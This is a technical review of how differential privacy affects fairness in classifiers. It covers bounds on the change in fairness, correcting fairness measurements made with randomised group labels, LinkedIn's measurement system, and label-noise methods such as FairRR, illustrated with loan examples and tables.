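Lower accuracy for a group does not determine how many of its members get loans. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) reproduces Pannekoek and Spigler's results for the Adult dataset at ε = 0.1.

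| Model | Accuracy | Statistical disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.1% | 0.131 ± 0.015 |
| Private neural network | 84.0% | 0.136 ± 0.002 |
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 0.158 ± 0.006 |
| Private logistic regression | 62.6% | 0.088 ± 0.081 |

Watson presents these results as evidence that privacy makes models less fair, but the neural network's disparity rose by only 0.005, well within the uncertainty of the baseline. The logistic regression's disparity fell by almost half, but its accuracy fell below the 76% that a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

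### A bound on the change in fairness

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves that the change in fairness has an upper limit that shrinks as the training data grow. It defines a fairness level F_k for each group k. For demographic parity, F_k compares the group's approval rate with the overall rate and is positive if the group's rate is higher.

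The proof has two steps. The first shows that the private model's weights are probably close to the baseline's, since more records mean less noise. The second shows that two models with similar weights make different decisions only about people near the cut-off. For a method that trains normally and then adds noise to the finished weights, the result is

$$\big|F_k^{\text{private}}-F_k^{\text{baseline}}\big|\;\le\;\chi_k\,\frac{\Lambda\sqrt{32\,m\,\log(1.25/\delta)\,\log(2/\zeta)}}{\mu\,n\,\varepsilon},$$

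with probability at least 1 − ζ. Here n is the number of records and m the number of weights. Λ limits the influence of any one record, and μ measures how strongly the training objective curves towards a single best model, which regularisation can ensure. The factor χ_k is larger when more people have scores close to the cut-off. With m, μ and the other factors fixed, ten times as many records make the bound about ten times tighter.

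Mangold and colleagues calculated the bounds for logistic regression at ε = 1, without sex as an input. For 182,339 photographs of celebrities, each described by 38 yes-or-no features, privacy could change demographic parity by at most 0.0975. For about 1.5 million census survey records, the limit was 0.0026. The bounds became informative only above about 100,000 records. Adult has fewer than half that many and German credit has 1,000, so the bounds are not very informative for two of the data sets that fairness researchers use most.

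The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction. If women's approval rate under the baseline model is five points below the overall rate, a bound of 0.0975 means their rate under the private model could be anywhere from about 15 points below the overall rate to about five points above it, so the private model could be much less fair, perfectly fair or biased the other way.

The theorem is compatible with the 2019 results. It requires a training objective with a single best solution, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that no gradient exceeds the limit Λ, so it covers only noisy training without clipping and does not apply to the steady pull towards the majority in the example with 900 men and 100 women. However, the second step of the proof holds for any two models, so a bound on the distance between a private neural network and its baseline would extend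 the result.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) studies when a model that satisfies parity on its training data will also satisfy it on new people. Its condition limits how much information the model contains about the sensitive attributes and features of the training records together, since limiting the information about the sensitive attribute alone is not enough. In this framework, if a model contains 0.01 nats (a unit of information) per training record, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 should differ between training and new data by at most about 0.07. Privacy noise limits this information, so it can help parity carry over to new people. But the bounds compare one model on two sets of people, so they do not limit the difference between a private model and its baseline. An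 experiment that tests both models on clean data already measures what happens on new people.

### Why these results do not carry over to a randomised group column

The artificial data set S1, in which the other feature reveals nothing about sex, illustrates the difference. Scaled up to 1,000 customers, it contains 150 women with x = 0, all of whom defaulted. A curator who publishes the counts of repayers and defaulters among them at ε = 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to each count. The lender still sees about 150 defaulters and almost no repayers, so it refuses these women, and the statistical disparity stays at 0.5.

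If the customers' phones randomise the sex column at the same ε, enough repaying men end up in that cell for the lender to approve the women, and the disparity falls to zero. With a million customers, the curator's noise would still be about 2.8 per count, and the randomised cell would keep the same proportions of repayers and defaulters. As the data grow, the curator's noise therefore becomes negligible, but the effect of mixing men and women remains unless the lender corrects for it.

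For this reason, a bound like Mangold and colleagues' cannot hold for uncorrected training on a randomised group column. The change of 0.5 in S1 remains however many records the lender collects. The finding that small groups lose the most accuracy does not carry over either. That loss occurs because noise and clipping make a small group's patterns harder to learn. Randomising the sex column instead removes information about who belongs to which group, and the decisions that change can be decisions about the larger group.

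## Measuring and enforcing fairness with obfuscated group labels

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers know the true group of everyone they test the classifier on. A lender whose customers randomise the sex they report doesn't have this information, so it has to use the noisy reports to check its classifier for unfairness or to make it fairer.

### How much smaller the gap looks

Suppose the lender's classifier does not use sex as an input, so its decisions do not depend on the noise. Let w be the share of men among the people tested, r₁ and r₀ the approval rates of men and women, and p the probability of a true report. A share λ = pw + (1 − p)(1 − w) of the people report "man", and their approval rate is

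$$\frac{p\,w\,r_1+(1-p)(1-w)\,r_0}{\lambda}.$$

Subtracting the corresponding rate for people who report "woman" gives

$$\text{measured gap}=\frac{w(1-w)}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\,(2p-1)\,(r_1-r_0).$$

With equal numbers of men and women, the fraction equals 1 and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2p − 1, which is 0.46 at ε = 1. A lender that approves 58% of men and 40% of women would measure approval rates of 53% and 45%, a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.18. The same formula applies to the equal opportunity gap, with w as the share of men among repayers.

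The measured gap shrinks much more when one group is small. If 50 of 1,000 customers are women, about 292 customers report "woman" at ε = 1, and only 37 of them are women. The table shows the measured gap as a share of the true gap. It also shows how many records the lender needs, after correcting for the noise, to match the precision of true labels when the two approval rates are similar.

| ε | Gap, equal groups | Records needed | Gap, 5% minority | Records needed |
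|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.2 times | 0.51 | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 0.46 | 4.7 times | 0.11 | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 17 times | 0.05 | 83 times |

A classifier that ignores the reported group is exactly fair between the reported groups if and only if it is exactly fair between the true ones. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) proves this for any number of groups and for several fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalised odds.

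If the classifier does use the reported group, the measurement can fail completely. Mozannar and colleagues construct a classifier that is fair on the reported groups but unfair on the true ones. For example, suppose 80% of repayers are men, ε = 1, and the other features reveal everyone's sex. Men then make up 92% of the repayers who report "man" and 60% of those who report "woman". A lender could approve half of the repayers in each reported group and choose only men. The measured equal opportunity gap would be zero, but the lender would approve 62.5% of male repayers and no female repayers.

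### Correcting the measurement

If the classifier ignores the reported groups, the lender can undo the noise with the same inversion as in noise-corrected training. With 100 men and 100 women at ε = 1, the lender would expect about 53 approvals among people who report "man" and 45 among those who report "woman", and the inversion turns these back into 58 approved men and 40 approved women. The lender recovers the total numbers of men and women the same way, then divides to get the approval rates. For equalised odds, Mozannar and colleagues do this separately for repayers and defaulters.

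The correction must also widen the margin of error. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (Friedberg and Rogers, 2022) shows that ordinary confidence intervals miss the true difference when group membership is noisy. With 10,000 customers at ε = 1, half of them women, the lender's uncorrected 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.10, although the true gap is 0.18. Dividing both ends by 0.46 gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.22. Adding customers narrows the uncorrected interval but doesn't move it closer to the true gap.

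If the lender only wants to know whether two groups differ at all, it can skip the correction, because dividing an estimate and its standard error by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. With more than two groups, Friedberg and Rogers found that tests designed to account for the noise can detect differences that ordinary tests miss.

The obfuscated labels were meant to let a company check hundreds of product experiments for unequal effects. Each user's group goes through randomised response once, and the company stores the result next to the user's ID. It can then join the table with new outcomes repeatedly without using up more of the privacy budget. Synthetic data would not allow this, because its records don't correspond to real users.

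The outcome being measured may also reveal a person's group. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) considers a model that runs on millions of phones and may work better for some groups than for others. Each phone randomises its owner's group and, if this changes the group, replaces the model's performance score with zero. It then randomises the score in either case. The estimated performance gap between groups is correct on average. At ε = 0.63, with scores from −1 to 1, the error stays below 0.1 with 99% probability for a million phones, and below 0.01 for 100 million. The error grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of users.

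The stated privacy budgets are too low. At a stated ε of 0.63, a woman's phone with the best possible score is about 2.4 times as likely as a man's to report "woman, good score", so the actual ε is about 0.9 by the definition of local differential privacy.

### LinkedIn's measurement system

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that LinkedIn uses to check its ranking algorithms for racial disparities among American members. Only about 6% of these members have volunteered their race or ethnicity, and LinkedIn did not trust them to be representative. Mozannar and colleagues show that volunteers are enough for measuring equalised odds when, within each group and true outcome, the choice to volunteer is unrelated to the classifier's prediction.

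For everyone else, the system estimates race from the member's surname and postcode, using census tables. The result is a set of probabilities, never a single category. In a made-up example from an earlier description of the system, a person called Diaz in one postcode has an 81% chance of being Hispanic. Each member then counts towards every group in proportion to these probabilities:

$$\text{average for group }j=\frac{\sum_i \Pr[\text{member } i \text{ belongs to } j]\;v_i}{\sum_i \Pr[\text{member } i \text{ belongs to } j]},$$

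where v is the outcome of interest, such as whether the algorithm wrongly flagged the member.

Two teams calculate these averages without showing each other their data. The responsible-AI team has the race probabilities and a product team has the outcomes.

1. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the teams can match records without seeing whose they are.
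2. The product team encrypts the outcomes with a scheme that lets others add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones.
3. The responsible-AI team computes the weighted sums on the encrypted outcomes, then multiplies numerator and denominator by the same random number.
4. The product team decrypts the two sums and divides them, which cancels the random number.

On artificial data with known gaps, this procedure gave the right answers to within 0.0003.

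Randomised response plays a minor part in the system. It protects the volunteers' answers by making 5.3% of them false, given six categories and ε = 4.5. Osoba and colleagues concede that this is weak protection by itself, and they rely mainly on encryption and on deleting individual records after each measurement. An earlier design would have stored the randomised answers, much as Friedberg and Rogers, also at LinkedIn, had proposed. LinkedIn rejected it partly because a permanent table would have linked some members to deliberately false labels (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*).

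The system's estimates also understate gaps, because many names and addresses are weak evidence of race. Suppose two groups are the same size. For a quarter of people, the name and address give a 90% chance of belonging to the first group, for another quarter 10%, and for the rest 50%. If outcomes depend only on the group, the gap between the weighted averages is 32% of the true gap, so a true gap of 0.18 is estimated as about 0.06. Osoba and colleagues list this as a limitation.

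The lender can correct for the shrinkage by dividing by 2p − 1, but LinkedIn has no such constant because its shrinkage depends on the source of the disparity. If an algorithm treats people differently based only on name and address, and the probabilities are accurate, the weighted averages are exactly right. The gap between them is too small if the algorithm also disadvantages one group among people with the same name and address.

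Osoba and colleagues report results for an algorithm that ranks members and another that recommends items. For the ranking algorithm, they compared black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign that either group ranked too high or too low in the top six positions. The quality of the recommendations did not differ significantly among six racial and ethnic groups.

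These findings are stronger evidence against large disparities than against moderate ones. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. For two equally precise estimates, the difference must be about 1.4 times as large as a standard significance test requires. The intervals also do not account for errors in the race estimates.

### Equalised odds with noisy groups

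To close the gap, a lender that has only randomised group labels can use Mozannar and colleagues' two-step method for equalised odds.

The lender first splits its records in half. On one half it trains a classifier that does not use the reported sex, while limiting the equalised odds gap between the reported groups. The training algorithm repeatedly raises the weight on the group whose error rates deviate most and retrains. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. This step is not enough on its own because the measured gap is smaller than the true one. With equal groups and ε = 1, a limit of 0.05 on the measured gap permits a true gap of about 0.11. The guarantee for this step also weakens as the classifier becomes more flexible.

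On the other half of the records, the lender corrects for the noise to estimate the true positive and false positive rates of real men and women. It then chooses four probabilities q, one for each combination of the first classifier's decision and the reported sex, and approves applicants at random with these probabilities. Since a man reports "man" with probability p, his chance of a loan after a first decision ŷ is

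$$p\,q_{\hat y,\text{man}}+(1-p)\,q_{\hat y,\text{woman}}.$$

The lender picks the probabilities that minimise errors while giving men and women, grouped by their true gender, the same true positive and false positive rates. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

The table applies the second step to the loan example with 100 men and 100 women, assuming the first classifier did not use sex and data are unlimited. The figures are not from the paper.

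| Group labels in the second step | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second step | men 80%, women 70% | men 25%, women 10% | 79.0% |
| True | 74% | 23% | 75.5% |
| ε = 3 | 74% | 24% | 75.2% |
| ε = 1 | 74% | 28% | 72.8% |
| ε = 0.5 | 73% | 34% | 69.5% |

At ε = 1, the lender approves everyone who passed the first classifier and reports "woman", 87% of those who passed but report "man", and 28% of those who failed but report "woman". Many of the reports are false, so the lender has to override more decisions than it would with true labels. Equalised odds remains achievable at any ε above zero, but achieving it lowers accuracy more as the noise grows.

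The method comes with a guarantee. With k groups, n records and a smallest combination of group and outcome that makes up a share m of the data, the final equalised odds gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{8kC^2}{m^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(64/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad C=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+k-2}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The limit does not depend on how flexible the classifier is, which is the main advantage over the first step alone. Using four times as many records halves the limit. When ε is small, C is close to 1/ε, so keeping the same limit after halving ε takes about 16 times as many records. By a similar bound, the classifier's accuracy approaches that of the best fair classifier.

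The bound gives the rate at which the gap shrinks but very little information about its size. In the loan example, m is 0.2. With 50,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is above 8, although no gap can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take 1.4 billion records.

The guarantee also requires that the noise depend only on the true group and that the lender know its probabilities. New applicants must randomise their sex in the same way as past customers did, which is harder to arrange if the lender sees identity documents. If the lender entered applicants' true sex into the rule for ε = 1, it would approve 69% of the men and 78% of the women who would repay, with false positive rates of 22% and 35% respectively. The equalised odds gap would be 0.14, almost as large as the original 0.15, but in favour of women instead of men. To avoid this, the lender would have to randomise the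 sex on the document or recalculate the four probabilities.

The rule also gives applicants who differ only in reported sex different chances of a loan. Lending law may forbid this, but Mozannar and colleagues set that question aside.

On Adult, with logistic regression and sex as the sensitive attribute, the two-step classifier had a smaller gap than the first step alone at every ε, and lower accuracy. At small ε the limit in the first step had no effect, because the noise had already brought the measured gap below that limit.

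### Noise designed to make the data look fair

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh instead try to use the noise itself to make the classifier fairer. They look for the random reporting rule that minimizes the difference between the reported groups in the rate of positive labels. A fair coin toss would do this best, so they also require the rule to use the full privacy budget ε.

For two groups, the best rule has people in the larger group tell the truth half the time and people in the smaller group tell it with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. If a mechanism has group 0 tell the truth with probability p and group 1 with probability q, and the groups' shares are π₀ and π₁, the remaining label gap as a share of the original is

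$$\frac{\pi_0\pi_1\,(p+q-1)}{\big(\pi_0(1-p)+\pi_1q\big)\big(\pi_0p+\pi_1(1-q)\big)}.$$

With p = q, this is the shrinkage factor from the start of the section. The table uses groups of 33% and 67%. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the ε at which randomised response leaves the same label gap as their rule.

| | Randomised response, ε = 1 | Their rule, ε = 1 | Randomised response, ε = 0.68 |
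|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports, smaller group | 73% | 82% | 66% |
| Truthful reports, larger group | 73% | 50% | 66% |
| Truthful reports overall | 73% | 60% | 66% |
| People who report the smaller group | 42% | 60% | 44% |
| Remaining label gap | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Records needed to measure disparity | 5 times | 11 times | 10 times |

At the same ε, their rule leaves 0.29 of the original label gap and randomised response leaves 0.42, because their rule adds more noise than the privacy guarantee requires. Randomised response at ε = 0.68 leaves the same gap as their rule, with more privacy and more truthful reports. A lender that wants a smaller gap could therefore lower ε instead of changing the rule.

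The rule's effect on a classifier depends on which group is larger. Suppose men are the larger group, and at some profile the lender approves men and refuses women. In the majority-vote model, the women gain approval once the men's margin is 2 − e^(−ε) times the women's, compared with e^ε times under randomised response. The majority-vote threshold never exceeds 2, however weak the privacy. In S1, where the men's margin is 2.33 times the women's, randomised response at ε = 1 left the disparity at 0.5, but this rule removes it at any ε by approving the women who will default. In S3, where the groups are equally large and the rule may treat either as the larger, treating the men as the larger group reverses the disparity from 0.40 to −0.34 at every ε.

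The rule therefore still has an effect when ε is very large. In Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's comparison with randomised response on law student data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the rule nearly halved both the statistical disparity and the equal opportunity gap at large ε. On the Adult dataset, the improvement was at least two percentage points.

### Comparisons with other fairness methods

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared their rule, at ε = 1, with two methods that use the true groups and provide no privacy. FairProjection adjusts a trained classifier, and FairBalance reweights the training records. Each cell below gives the other method's result first and their rule's result second. The mean odds gap is the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates.

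| Data set | Other method | Accuracy | Main gap | Mean odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FairProjection | 86.1%, 86.1% | statistical disparity: 0.115, 0.110 | 0.067, 0.058 |
| COMPAS | FairProjection | 68.1%, 68.1% | statistical disparity: 0.268, 0.243 | 0.223, 0.202 |
| Bank marketing | FairBalance | 84.5%, 90.1% | equal opportunity: 0.086, 0.037 | 0.023, 0.027 |
| German credit | FairBalance | 70.4%, 76.3% | equal opportunity: 0.197, 0.197 | 0.172, 0.206 |

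The rule does clearly better than FairBalance on the main gap for COMPAS and bank marketing, and it is about six points more accurate on both data sets where the table compares the two. On German credit, the two methods tie on equal opportunity. FairBalance has the smaller mean odds gap on both, though the confidence intervals overlap. On a fifth data set, about pupils' mathematics grades, the two methods performed about equally.

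Ghoukasian and Asoodeh compared their rule with FairProjection only at the accuracy their rule reached. FairProjection also lets users accept lower accuracy in exchange for a smaller disparity. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's rule has no such setting, and on COMPAS it leaves a disparity of 0.24.

They also used the rule instead of randomised response in the two-step method of Mozannar and colleagues. On the law student data, accuracy was similar and the equalised odds gap was smaller at most values of ε. On Adult, the gap was smaller at large ε, but at small ε their rule gave higher accuracy and a larger gap.

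### Does fairer data make a fairer classifier?

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh justify their aim with a theorem that connects a smaller label gap to a smaller statistical disparity. But the theorem never covers their mechanism, which always breaks the condition that each group makes up the same share of both data sets. In the example above, the smaller group's share rises from 33% to 60% of the reports. Even if the groups are equally large, one grows to 66% of the reports at ε = 1.

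Randomised response keeps the groups' shares the same when the groups are the same size, so it allows a proper test of the theorem. Suppose 60% of men and 50% of women repay, and the features other than sex predict repayment perfectly. The best classifier approves exactly the people who repay, whether the lender trains it on true or randomised sex. This example satisfies the theorem's other conditions.

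At ε = 1, the label gap and the classifier's disparity between the reported groups both fall from 0.10 to 0.046. The theorem implies that this disparity must fall when the label gap does. But the lender still makes the same decision about every applicant, so the gap between real men and real women is still 0.10. In this case, the theorem describes only the shrinkage caused by noisy test labels.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh found smaller gaps on clean test data, so their rule can change real decisions. The likely explanation, as with randomised response, is that men and women end up in the same noisy cells. That mechanism can also reverse a gap, and the label gap does not indicate when this will happen.

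### Flipping labels to reach a chosen disparity

*FairRR* flips labels at unequal rates to give men and women different cut-offs, and it lets the lender choose the disparity. For statistical disparity, the cut-offs of the most accurate classifier within the chosen limit are

$$\text{men: }\ \tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{t}{\pi_1}\Big),\qquad \text{women: }\ \tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{t}{\pi_0}\Big),$$

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of men and women, and a larger t gives a smaller gap in men's favour. Similar formulas cover equal opportunity and the false positive gap.

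When t is positive, the lender keeps each man's "repaid" label and each woman's "defaulted" label with probability 1/(1 + t/π), where π is the share of people in that person's group, and otherwise switches it to the opposite label. The lender leaves all other labels unchanged.

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. The men's chances of repaying are spread evenly between 20% and 100%, and the women's between 0% and 80%. If the lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 50%, it approves 62.5% of men and 37.5% of women.

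| t | Labels flipped | Cut-offs, men and women | Approved, men and women | Statistical disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50%, 50% | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 11 | 55%, 45% | 56.3%, 43.8% | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 6 | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 0 |

Here the flips apply to men's "repaid" and women's "defaulted" labels. Reaching parity costs 1.25 percentage points of accuracy.

A real lender does not know the distribution of repayment chances, so *FairRR* finds t by trial. It tries the midpoint of the possible range, flips the labels, trains a classifier and measures the disparity. If the disparity is too large, it searches the upper half next, and otherwise the lower half. Since a larger t never increases the disparity of the ideal classifier, a few rounds are usually enough. The guarantee holds for a classifier that learns the noisy probabilities correctly and uses a cut-off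 of one half.

The flips give no local differential privacy, and the lender needs everyone's true sex and true repayment record to choose and make them. The lender could flip all the labels again at a single rate before passing them on, which would give each label local differential privacy without changing the cut-offs. The classifier would then need more training data, as with any symmetric label noise, and it would still need every applicant's true sex.
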